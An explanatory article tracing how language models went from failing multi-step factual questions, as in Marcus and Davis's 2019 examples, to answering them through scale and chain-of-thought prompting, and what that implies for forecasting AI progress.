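# How language models came to answer multi-step factual questions, and what that did to forecasts of AI progress

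## What is a multi-step factual question?

A multi-step factual question is one whose answer requires combining two or more separate facts. One example is "Was Ella Fitzgerald alive in 1960?" To work it out, a person needs to know both the year the singer was born (1917) and the year she died (1996), and then check that 1960 falls between them.

Marcus and Davis used the question as a test in *Rebooting AI*, their 2019 book on the limits of AI at the time, and the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha got it wrong. Critics took failures like this as a sign that the field needed new methods. Within a few years, language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, were answering many such questions. The episode has since become a useful case for studying how well people can forecast progress in AI.

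### Language models and what they store

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers make one by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After billions or trillions of these adjustments, the network predicts well, partly because it has learned facts from the text. For example, a network that gives "1917" a high probability after "Ella Fitzgerald was born in" has stored the year of her birth in some form.

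Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Training computation is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A prompt is the text that a user gives the trained model to continue or respond to. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models.

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) describes tests of T5, a Google model that learned by restoring words missing from text instead of predicting the next word. One of its training sentences might be about President Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882, with pieces removed. The researchers then trained T5 further on pairs of questions and answers and asked it questions such as when Roosevelt was born, without giving it a document to consult. They called this closed-book question answering,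 after the exam in which students must rely on memory. An open-book system receives a relevant text along with the question or searches for one.

Closed-book scores rose with model size. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of questions from quiz-league websites, T5 scored 29.1% with 220 million parameters and 50.1% with 11 billion. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports the same trend in a family of small models. All of them improved considerably when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, though the larger models, which already had more of the material in memory, improved less in relative terms.

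Nearly all of this concerns single facts. Roberts and colleagues said they were not addressing questions with several steps. They also pointed out that training does not guarantee that a model learns any particular fact, and that a model that lacks the fact tends to produce a realistic-looking answer anyway. These two weaknesses of closed-book answering matter more when a question has several steps, because a wrong answer at the first step makes the later steps wrong too.

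### Hops and bridge entities

Researchers call each factual step a hop and usually call multi-step factual questions "multi-hop". A hop goes from an entity to a fact about it. One can write it as a function in which a relation r, applied to an entity e, returns another entity. A two-hop question then has three parts.

- First fact: r₁(e₁) = e₂
- Second fact: r₂(e₂) = e₃
- Question: what is r₂(r₁(e₁))?

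One example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" Here e₁ is Scarlett Johansson and r₁ is "year of birth", so e₂ is 1984. The second relation, r₂, is "country that hosted the Summer Olympics in that year", and e₃ is the United States, since the 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles. The year 1984 is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops. The question doesn't state it, but anyone who answers by working through the facts has to identify it. "Entity" here covers years and numbers as well as people and places.

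Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, use letters to describe the pattern. A model learns that A leads to B and that B leads to C, and the question is whether it can get from A to C. Language models can store both facts correctly and still fail to combine them, even though doing so is trivial for a person with a pencil.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defines a k-hop question as k relations applied one after another, with k − 1 bridge entities between the starting point and the answer. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt gave models a three-hop question. He asked for the flower of the US state whose number in the order of joining the union is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. The two bridge entities are the number 37 and Nebraska.

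The Fitzgerald question has no bridge entity, because a system can retrieve her birth and death dates independently and then compare them. In the Johansson question, a system must find the first fact before it can identify the second. Greenblatt tested both arrangements, asking models either to follow a chain of facts or to add independently recalled numbers, such as the age at which one person died and the atomic number of an element. The models did better at the addition, though by less than he had expected. Success on questions like the one about Fitzgerald is therefore weaker evidence that a model can follow a chain than it might seem.

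Counting hops is also less clear-cut than the notation suggests. "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" formally has two hops, from the number to Andrew Johnson and from Johnson to his birthday. But texts so often introduce presidents by number that Greenblatt thinks "17th US president" is almost another name for Johnson, which makes the question closer to a single hop. He tried to keep such phrases out of his test. The number of steps a question takes depends partly on what was in the model's training data, which an outside researcher can only estimate.

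### Written steps and latent reasoning

A model can answer the Johansson question in two ways. One is to write out its steps: Johansson was born in 1984, the 1984 Summer Olympics were in Los Angeles, so the country is the United States. Researchers call these intermediate steps a chain of thought. The steps help the model answer because it produces text piece by piece and takes its own earlier output as part of its input. Once it has written "1984", the second hop is an ordinary single-fact question about the 1984 Olympics.

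The model can also answer immediately, using latent reasoning, which means it finds the bridge entity and uses it within its internal computation without writing down any intermediate steps. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

A short answer does not prove that the reasoning was latent, because a service may hide the chain of thought. Greenblatt faced this problem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has no setting to turn off its reasoning. He wrote the beginning of the model's reply himself so that it would answer immediately, and he marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He acknowledged a small chance that some hidden reasoning still went undetected.

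Whether a model writes out steps is separate from whether it has documents. In another of Greenblatt's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received tables listing every fact it needed and had to answer without writing any steps. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model made two and three hops without error. That task required no stored knowledge, only matching entries from one table to the next. Answering a closed-book question without written steps requires more, because the model must both recall the facts and join them. Failures have been most persistent in this condition.

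### Neighbouring kinds of question

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) study chains of facts and other two-step tasks, writing them all as g(f(x)). One task goes from a book to its author to the author's year of birth (*The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, John Boyne, 1971). Another adds 100 to a number and doubles the result, so 922 becomes 1,022 and then 2,044. Simple arithmetic can have the same form as a factual chain because in both cases the question determines the steps and their order.

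A mathematical proof is different because the problem does not state the steps, and finding them is most of the difficulty. Even a solver who has the intermediate results may not see how to finish. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the model Qwen3-8B on 18 families of mathematics problems that an audit had labelled as genuine failures of combination, giving it an outline of the solution and every intermediate answer. The model solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. On one of the other two, it could solve both intermediate problems by itself every time, but it failed the full problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers. In a two-hop factual question, anyone who has the bridge entity and knows the second fact has the answer.

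Common-sense puzzles also differ from multi-step factual questions in that a person answers them from general understanding, without following a chain of recorded facts. Marcus and Davis also asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, "Is a shark a vehicle?" No reference work is likely to list the answer, which depends on a general grasp of what sharks and vehicles are. A system might do well on such puzzles and badly on multi-step factual questions, or the reverse.

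### Measuring failure to combine

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 two-hop questions and also ask about each single fact separately. The model gets both single facts right for 80 of the questions. Its latent composability is the share of those 80 that it answers correctly without writing out any steps. If it answers 48 correctly, that share is 48/80, or 60%. Its compositionality gap is the share of the 80 that it gets wrong in the same test, which is 32/80, or 40%.

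The 40% figure divides by the 80 questions whose hops the model knows, which separates failures to combine facts from ignorance of those facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick, who take the term "compositionality gap" from a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, define it in their text as a proportion of all examples, which would make it 32% here. In their graph of results, however, they divide only by the questions whose hops the model knows.

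The total score does not distinguish missing facts from a failure to combine known ones. If the model in the example gets none of the other 20 questions right, it scores 48 out of 100, with 20 failures due to missing facts and 32 due to failed combination. A smaller model that knew both facts for only 10 of the questions and answered 6 of them correctly would score 6%, with the same latent composability of 60%. Since larger models store more facts, a benchmark score can rise steeply with model size even if the skill of combining facts has not changed.

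Open-book tests need the same care, except that the model may be missing a document rather than a fact. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on multi-step scientific questions while they searched for sources. In 87.3% of wrong answers, on average, the search had already found the correct evidence for the final answer, so it isn't clear that more searching would have helped.

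Measured gaps can be large. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop questions, and the models answered almost all of the underlying single-fact questions correctly. Qwen3-1.7B got all 40 single facts right but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, a gap of 40%. When the same combined questions were phrased differently, it got 14 right and the gap fell to 30%. With only 20 questions, two more correct answers move the gap by 10 percentage points. The typical mistake was to give the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a starker case, with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For one group of people in the test, the model could identify the friend and give the friend's birthday, but it failed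 on the combined question.

Correct answers also need scrutiny, because a model may have guessed or used a shortcut. A random guess would get the Fitzgerald question right half the time. To limit lucky guesses, Greenblatt designed his questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. A shortcut may be, for example, a learned association between the first entity and the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out such shortcuts.

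The compositionality gap may be very different when researchers let models write out their steps, so a reported gap means little unless readers know whether this was allowed. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared ordinary models with reasoning models on four two-step tasks. Two were factual, one was arithmetical, and one involved finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. For DeepSeek, it was 41% for the ordinary model V3 and 31% for the reasoning model R1. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about the cause of OpenAI's larger drop because the company does not publish how its models work and both models can use external tools.

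## Why did researchers expect such questions to need new methods?

Marcus and Davis finished the text of *Rebooting AI* in January 2019, when people usually put factual questions to a search engine, a voice assistant or an online database. The book's chapter on language, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, describes how these services handled questions that need more than one fact. Their failures are evidence about a different kind of system from the large language models that later answered such questions.

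### What Marcus and Davis tested

The chapter cites a New York Times article of 25 April 2017, which mentioned that the day would have been Ella Fitzgerald's 100th birthday, and asks whether she was alive in 1990, 1960 and 1860. A reader can work out that she was born in 1917, but must also know that people are alive at all times between their birth and their death and at no other time, which the article had no need to mention. Later in the chapter, Marcus and Davis put the 1960 question to Wolfram Alpha, which answers from large built-in databases. It could give Fitzgerald's dates of birth and death on request, but it misread the question as "Is Ella Fitzgerald alive?" and answered "No".

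Marcus and Davis also tried Talk to Books, a Google service from 2018 that searched the sentences of 100,000 books. They asked it, "Who was the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980?" A person with a list of the justices can find the answer, William Brennan, in a couple of minutes, but Talk to Books failed. According to Marcus and Davis, it failed because no sentence in the books gave the answer outright, and the service could not infer anything beyond what a sentence contained.

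In the summer of 2019, Marcus and Davis repeated their tests. Wolfram Alpha still got the Fitzgerald question wrong. Talk to Books returned 20 passages about the Supreme Court, none of which mentioned Brennan. Google's main search engine now answered "Who is currently on the Supreme Court?" with the full list of justices, whereas in April 2018 it had named only John Roberts. It could also name the justices for years with a famous case, such as 1973, when the court decided the abortion case *Roe v. Wade*. But for 1980, it highlighted John Jay, the court's first chief justice.

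Two critics picked these few questions, so they cannot show how often the systems failed. They are more useful as a record of how each system went wrong.

### Where a second step caused trouble

Question-answering systems of the time mostly worked in one of two ways. Some translated the question into a query and looked up the answer in a database. Others searched a collection of texts for a relevant passage and copied out the words that seemed to answer the question.

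The chapter gives "What is the capital of Mississippi?" as an example of successful lookup. Google parsed the question, working out its grammar and what the user wanted to know, and found "Jackson" in a table its engineers had prepared. No table is likely to have an entry for the oldest justice of 1980. A system would need to find who was on the court that year, look up nine dates of birth and pick the earliest. Computers can do this easily once a programmer has written the query. The hard part was turning an English sentence into the right query, and Wolfram Alpha failed at this step on the Fitzgerald question even though it had the facts.

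Engineers could fix individual cases, and Marcus and Davis accepted that it would be easy to program a correct list of the current justices. But questions can combine relations in too many ways for engineers to program each combination separately. A database with 100 relations (such as date of birth, capital city and spouse) allows up to 10,000 ordered pairs of relations and a million ordered triples.

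Searching for a passage raises a different problem. Talk to Books turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and returned the 20 sentences whose numbers were closest to those of the question. This works if one sentence contains the answer and resembles the question. For the question about the Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth, the second fact is in a sentence about Los Angeles and 1984, which does not obviously resemble a question about an actress. A system can look for that sentence only after it has found the bridge entity, 1984.

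Copying out an answer fails when the answer isn't in the text. In November 2018, Marcus and Davis gave a leading reading program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence a passage from the children's book *Farmer Boy*, in which a boy named Almanzo finds a wallet that Mr. Thompson has lost. The program correctly answered how much money was in the wallet, because the passage contains the words "Fifteen hundred dollars". But when asked who found the wallet, it answered "Mr. Thompson". A program that could only copy would also have failed on the Fitzgerald article, because the passage contains neither "1917" nor "yes".

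Marcus and Davis did not think better engineering of these stages would be enough. "Deep learning is not going to solve this problem", they wrote, referring to the use of neural networks with many layers that learn from large amounts of data. They argued that it lacked compositionality, a way of building the meaning of a complex sentence from the meanings of its parts. They thought it was just as serious that deep learning had no good way to bring in background knowledge, and said it also built no model of the situation a text describes. They wanted a foundation of ordinary computing operations, such as making a list and removing items from it. The voice assistant Siri would have needed these operations when a user asked for a fast food restaurant that was not McDonald's and got three McDonald's. They did not propose a return to older AI, because its hand-written templates handled structure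 well but failed as soon as the wording changed. Above all, they thought AI needed common sense, a basic understanding of how the world works, which both deep learning and older AI lacked.

### The argument from systematic thought

The complaint about compositionality was 30 years old by then. It goes back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a neural network. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

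1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is because thoughts have parts that can change places. "John" is the same symbol whether John does the loving or receives it, and mental processes respond to how the symbols are arranged.
3. Neural networks learn associations. Training adjusts their connections according to how often things occur together. A link from X to Y means that activity in X affects activity in Y, and cannot mean that X is a part of Y.
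4. A neural network therefore either fails to explain systematic thought or explains it by running a system of symbols, in which case the symbols are doing the explaining.

The third step needs the most defence, and Fodor and Pylyshyn supported it with an example. Suppose a network represents a belief by switching on a set of features. For "John loves Mary", it switches on John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", it switches on six features. But "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same six, so the network represents two different beliefs in the same way. More specific features, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, could separate them, but the network would then need about as many features as a language has sentences.

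Multi-step factual questions require something similar. In the Johansson question, a system with a general rule for finding the host of the Summer Olympics in a given year can apply it to any year, however it got that year. A system with only associations may do badly unless its training text happened to link Johansson with the Los Angeles Games.

Early critics of the argument included Chater and Oaksford (1990), who replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that it assumes connectionists do without structured representations, when many had tried to build them into networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, but held that such a network would no longer be a rival to the symbolic theory of mind. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma in which connectionism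 either fails to explain systematic thought or gives up its claim to be an alternative to the symbolic theory.

Only one side of that dilemma gives forecasters a reason to expect less of neural networks. A network that learned to process symbols would answer the Fitzgerald question, regardless of which theory of mind its success supported. The argument casts doubt on whether a network would learn this structure from examples alone, but experiments are needed to find out.

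### The SCAN experiments

The best-known experiments came from Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They built a small artificial language called SCAN. It has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", each of which corresponds to a sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni trained pairs of small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. One network read the command and the other produced the actions. They tried 180 designs and tested them on commands held back from training.

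| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks had learned what "jump" means by itself and had seen "run twice", "walk twice" and many other combinations, but they could not carry out "jump twice". They scored high on "turn left" because commands such as "walk left" require a left turn followed by a walk, so they had seen the left-turn action in many settings. The jump action, by contrast, occurred only in its own one-word command. Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in a small English-to-French translator. After it learned "I am daxy", with an invented adjective, they tested it on eight new sentences such as "you are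 daxy", and it translated only one correctly.

The researchers concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data. To fix this, they suggested training networks across many environments governed by similar rules, building in functions for words such as "twice", or giving them a separate memory for variables.

Other researchers disputed how much SCAN showed. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) responded that the test does not necessarily measure strong generalization. But Loula and colleagues used a revised set of tests and again found that the networks did not learn compositionally, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). Convolutional networks, another established design, did better but made unsystematic errors. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a new architecture that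 scored substantially higher on SCAN than other recurrent networks.

When Lake and Baroni added eight different combinations containing "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%. With 32 combinations, it reached 88.4%. A person would need none of these examples, and Lake and Baroni took the result as a sign that the networks had no real rule. But it also suggests that enough varied examples can partly make up for the missing rule, and a network trained on much of the internet sees far more variety than 32 examples. SCAN tested tiny networks trained only on SCAN, so applying its lessons to large language models was an argument by analogy.

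### What early language models could do

Direct tests of language models were also discouraging. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) gave eight reasoning tasks to five versions of BERT and RoBERTa, leading language models of the day that learn by filling in blanks in text.

One task, which the researchers called encyclopedic composition, consisted of two-hop questions such as "When did the band where John Lennon played first form?" Other questions asked for the spouse of an actor in a given film or the headquarters of a company that a given person had founded. The models chose from three answers, and the researchers made the wrong ones plausible by using nearby years or cities in the same country. They first trained the models on every individual fact that the questions required, so that the models had a chance to learn them, and only then on examples of combined questions.

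The five models scored between 46% and 53%, compared with 33% for guessing and 85% for humans. A control system without a language model's training on large amounts of text scored 54%, slightly better than all five. The researchers also tried removing almost all the words except those needed to identify the entities. The models' accuracy, averaged over different amounts of training, fell by at most 4 points, so they were making little use of the words that specified how to combine the facts.

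A task with no encyclopedic facts gave a similar result. With no extra training, the largest RoBERTa model was 98% accurate at deciding which of two people was younger. But when it was given three ages and asked whether the first, second or third person was the oldest, it scored 29%, slightly below chance. Its ability to compare two people was also fragile, and its accuracy fell to 12% when the researchers used a sentence about years of birth but filled in numbers that looked like ages.

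Talmor and colleagues warned that failure doesn't prove a model lacks the skill, because it might fail over the wording or for lack of background knowledge. The scores for encyclopedic composition also include questions whose facts a model may not have retained, so they don't measure latent composability in the sense defined earlier. They do show that these models did no better on two-hop questions than a system without their training.

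The same experiments also contain evidence that new methods might not be needed. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers trained it on ten times as much data and tuned the training more carefully. On the task of comparing two ages, the large RoBERTa scored 98%, while the standard large BERT scored 50%, no better than chance. Talmor and colleagues inferred that a language model could acquire surprising skills with the right data and training.

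### The case for scale, and Gopher

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, as predicting that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person "less than one second of thought", either immediately or in the near future. This prediction does not clearly cover multi-step factual questions, because working out who was the oldest justice in 1980, for example, takes a person much longer than a second.

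A more specific case for scale appears in the work of researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, who trained a language model called Gopher. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, point out that people can express a great many intellectual tasks as text in and text out. A system that predicts text well enough might therefore perform them without separate training for each one. There was also a measured trend. Kaplan and others had found that a model's prediction error on text falls with its size according to a power law. In simplified form,

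L = a · N^(−b),

where L is the error, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are positive constants. Each doubling of N multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had then delivered the predicted gains. Rae and colleagues believed that language models, treated with caution, would be "a powerful tool to capture some of the richness of human intelligence".

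The power law describes only the average error over all text. Few sentences depend on joining two facts that the text has not already joined, so the average could fall for a long time whether or not models were getting better at joining them. To learn how scale affects a particular skill, researchers have to test that skill in models of different sizes.

Gopher allowed such a comparison across many skills. Its developers trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on the same amount of text from the same collection. Gopher, the largest, had about 800 times as many parameters as the large version of BERT. On 79 of 152 tasks, it beat the best of the smaller models by more than 25% in relative terms. On reading-comprehension questions from high-school English exams, the model with 7.1 billion parameters scored 30.6% and Gopher scored 71.6%.

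Scale helped much less with mathematics, logic and common sense, and on a few tasks, including high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Scale also helped only partly with fact-checking. When models had to judge claims from memory, the larger ones were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from those that could not be settled. The researchers thought the larger models simply knew more facts.

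This was a serious finding, since the researchers had every reason to hope that scale would work, but it covered only certain kinds of mathematics and logic and did not isolate the ability to chain facts together. The scoring method may also have affected the results. On these tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each multiple-choice answer, so the model could not write out any steps. Scale also produced some abrupt improvements. On a task about identifying figures of speech, accuracy rose from 16.8% with 7.1 billion parameters to 52.7% with 280 billion, and Rae and colleagues remarked that scale sometimes seemed to "unlock" an ability.

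### Three different claims

Participants in the debate conflated three claims: that current systems fail, that this approach cannot succeed, and that a breakthrough is needed. Marcus and Davis make versions of all three in their chapter. They report failures, rule out deep learning as the solution, and call for something that combines the strengths of deep learning and older AI. They also say that machine understanding is possible in principle.

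Readers sometimes confused the claims, and Marcus stated them more strongly in some places than in others. A review in the London Review of Books, *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, took the book to mean that machine learning "will always fall short" of real general intelligence. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, Marcus suggested more mildly that deep learning might not be enough, and that researchers should look for another idea to combine with it.

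The claim that current systems failed was well supported, since Wolfram Alpha, Talk to Books and BERT had all failed in tests that other people could repeat. But such a claim is true only of particular systems on particular dates. In August 2018, Google Translate mistranslated a sentence by Marcus and Davis about an electrician who "works on Sundays", using the French verb for a machine working, not a person. By March 2019 it translated the sentence correctly, but it made the same mistake when they changed "electrician" to "engineer". They argued that such problems would recur as long as the basic algorithm stayed the same.

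That last step, from a failure to the claim that the approach cannot succeed, needs the extra premise that the failure comes from something more data, computation or training would not change. Fodor and Pylyshyn offered such a premise. The SCAN and oLMpics results were consistent with it, but neither tested it on networks anywhere near the size of GPT-3. "This approach" could also mean recurrent networks, neural networks in general or training by text prediction, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

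The claim that a breakthrough is needed is a forecast, and its truth does not depend on the other two claims. Deep learning might be a sound approach that still needs a breakthrough, such as a better way to train it, before it succeeds. Or current systems might fail only because they are too small, in which case no breakthrough is needed.

### Four kinds of change that might count as a breakthrough

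Whether the forecast came true also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. At least four kinds of change are candidates.

- A larger model keeps the same basic design and training task, and adds parameters, data or computation. OpenAI went from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3.
- A new way of prompting leaves the model as it is and changes the text that a user gives it. GPT-3's users, for instance, could improve its answers by putting a few solved examples in the prompt.
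- A new training stage gives a model further training after it has learned to predict text. By 2021, researchers had trained the models FLAN and T0 to follow written instructions, which Rae and colleagues noted had improved their performance on unfamiliar tasks.
- A new architecture changes the design of the network itself, as the researchers did who separated syntax from meaning to solve SCAN.

Lake and Baroni's networks were recurrent, while BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-3 and Gopher are all Transformers, a 2017 design that lets a network relate each word directly to other words in the text. The oLMpics results show that this change of architecture was not enough by itself, at least in models of BERT's size.

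These researchers had different changes in mind. Marcus and Davis wanted operations on lists and explicit models of a situation, which would most naturally mean a new architecture. Lake and Baroni suggested new architectures too, but also a new kind of training. Rae and colleagues doubted only that scale would be enough for some kinds of reasoning. If a better prompt or an extra training stage solved the problem, Rae and colleagues could still be right that scale alone was not enough, but Marcus and Davis would be wrong about deep learning.

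The four changes also take very different amounts of time. Once someone discovers a useful prompt, anyone with access to a suitable model can try it the same day. A new architecture has to work in small experiments before a laboratory will spend millions of dollars training a large model with it. A forecaster who heard in 2019 that answering multi-step questions needed a breakthrough, and concluded that the breakthrough was many years away, was assuming that it would be one of the slower changes.

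## When did language models begin to answer them, and what made the difference?

Language models began to answer multi-step factual questions fairly well between 2020 and 2022. Researchers attributed the early improvement mainly to much larger models and to new prompts that led models to write out their steps. Further training and search tools brought later gains. GPT-3 and the other models in the early experiments were Transformers, as BERT had been, so the early gains did not depend on a new architecture.

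### GPT-3 and trivia from memory

GPT-3 was mainly a larger version of GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, describes almost the same architecture, except that in some layers each word draws on only part of the earlier text. OpenAI trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text and called the largest GPT-3.

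The researchers gave GPT-3 trivia questions with no solved examples, with one, and with a longer list (the prompt had room for between 10 and 100). On TriviaQA it scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%, respectively. The largest T5 model had scored 50.1%, or 60.5% with an additional training procedure designed for answering such questions. GPT-3 had no further training on questions and answers, but with the longer list it also beat the 68.0% scored by a system that could search 21 million documents.

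GPT-3 did less well on two other benchmarks. On Natural Questions, which often asks for fine details from Wikipedia, its best score was 29.9%, against 36.6% for T5. On WebQuestions, it got only 14.4% right with no examples in the prompt, but 41.5% with a list of them. The examples did not change the model's parameters, so it must already have stored many of the facts that it failed to give without them.

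The TriviaQA scores may be too high. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. According to *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021), the training text may have included most of the TriviaQA test questions with their answers.

GPT-3 was less reliable when a question needed two facts. Press and colleagues asked models of the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, the models kept failing on these questions even when they could supply each fact separately. But a later version of GPT-3, apparently with extra training in following instructions, got 65.9% of the questions right on StrategyQA, a yes-or-no benchmark, when it had to answer immediately, while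 guessing would get about half.

### StrategyQA and unstated steps

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 questions that do not state the steps needed to answer them. The paper contrasts "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Both have the same answer for the same reason, but only the first makes it clear that the solver should compare dates. StrategyQA consists of questions like the second. Another asks whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery. To answer it, the solver must find out what kind of battery the car has, what it is made of, at what temperature that material melts, and whether a microwave gets that hot. The training questions need 2.93 steps on average, according to *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023).

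Geva and colleagues wanted questions that models could not answer by picking up on patterns in the wording. They gave paid workers a single term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", and asked them to write a question about it. They rejected a question if at least four of five fixed versions of RoBERTa answered it correctly, or if all three of another set did. They kept retraining that second set on the questions collected so far. People got 87% of the final questions right, and the best system the researchers tried got about 66%. Models similar to RoBERTa were bound to do badly on questions chosen this way, so the 21-point gap exaggerates how far they trailed people on ordinary questions.

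The Fitzgerald question is closer to the easier type. The words "alive in 1960" make it fairly clear that the solver has to compare dates.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

The next advance came from prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a few examples of written reasoning could lead a large model to write out its own, without further training. One case in the paper shows Google's 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA working through a StrategyQA question about two painters.

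1. The researchers took several solved questions and wrote out the reasoning for each. For "Would a pear sink in water?", the reasoning is that a pear is less dense than water, so it would float.
2. They put these examples in the prompt, followed by a new question: "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?"
3. LaMDA continued the pattern and wrote that Leonardo lived in the 15th century. That sentence became part of its input for everything that followed.
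4. It then wrote that Pollock lived in the 20th century.
5. With both centuries in the text, it wrote that Leonardo could not have trained Pollock, and answered "no".

Let q be the question, a the answer, and s₁ and s₂ the sentences about the two painters. A model that answers immediately computes P(a | q), the probability of each answer given only the question. If it writes s₁ and s₂ first, it computes P(a | q, s₁, s₂) and only has to compare two centuries.

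Wei and colleagues tested five families of models on StrategyQA, giving them only the question and no documents.

| Model | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 53.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3, later version (175 billion) | 65.9% | 65.4% |
| Codex (size not given) | 67.1% | 73.2% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 68.6% | 77.8% |

PaLM, the largest of the Google models in this test, gained the most. With written steps, it scored 75.6% according to the paper's main text and 77.8% according to the full table of results, both above the earlier best of 69.4%. PaLM was already within a point of that record without writing any steps. Size and prompting therefore both contributed, and the prompt did little for GPT-3 or the smaller models. Even with written steps, PaLM scored about ten points below people.

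Writing out the steps evidently helped because the model could use them to work out the answer. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations, that a longer reply gives the network more computation before it answers and that mentioning a subject brings back facts about it. They tested the first by having the model write only a row of dots before answering, and the second by having it write its reasoning after the answer. One task was to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, such as one in which João Moutinho catches a pass in the NFC championship. This requires combining two facts, that Moutinho plays soccer and that the championship belongs to American football. LaMDA scored 59.5% with an ordinary prompt, 61.6% with dots, 63.0% with reasoning after the answer, and 85.8% with reasoning before it. On the same task, PaLM reached 95.4%, compared with 84% for an unaided sports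 enthusiast.

These gains depended on who wrote the examples. When two other members of the team wrote their own sets, LaMDA scored 75.4% on the sports task with one and 81.1% with the other.

Written steps also did not guarantee good reasoning. Asked whether a sophist would use an épée, LaMDA wrote that a sophist is skilled in persuasion and that an épée is a type of sword, and concluded that a sophist could use one. Both facts are true, but the answer depended on when sophists and épées existed, which LaMDA's steps left out. The researchers also warned that a model can easily reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question by wrong reasoning. They checked LaMDA's steps on arithmetic problems and found that nearly all the correct answers had sound reasoning, but they did not check its steps on factual questions.

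Wei and colleagues concluded that testing a model with an ordinary prompt gives only a lower bound on what it can do. DeepMind's 2021 tests of logic and mathematics may also have understated Gopher's ability, because the model had to answer without writing out its steps.

### Did anyone repeat the 2019 questions?

No one seems to have published a systematic retest of Marcus and Davis's questions on later language models. The Pollock question is a close substitute for the one about Ella Fitzgerald, since both require comparing when things happened. LaMDA answered it correctly in 2022, three years after Wolfram Alpha failed the Fitzgerald question for the second time. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence, but the StrategyQA scores, which cover many questions, also suggest that language models had begun to answer multi-step questions.

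The same questions would now be a weak test of reasoning. *Rebooting AI* has been in print since 2019, and other writers have discussed its examples, so a recent model may have memorized that William Brennan was the oldest justice in 1980. New questions of the same form would be better evidence.

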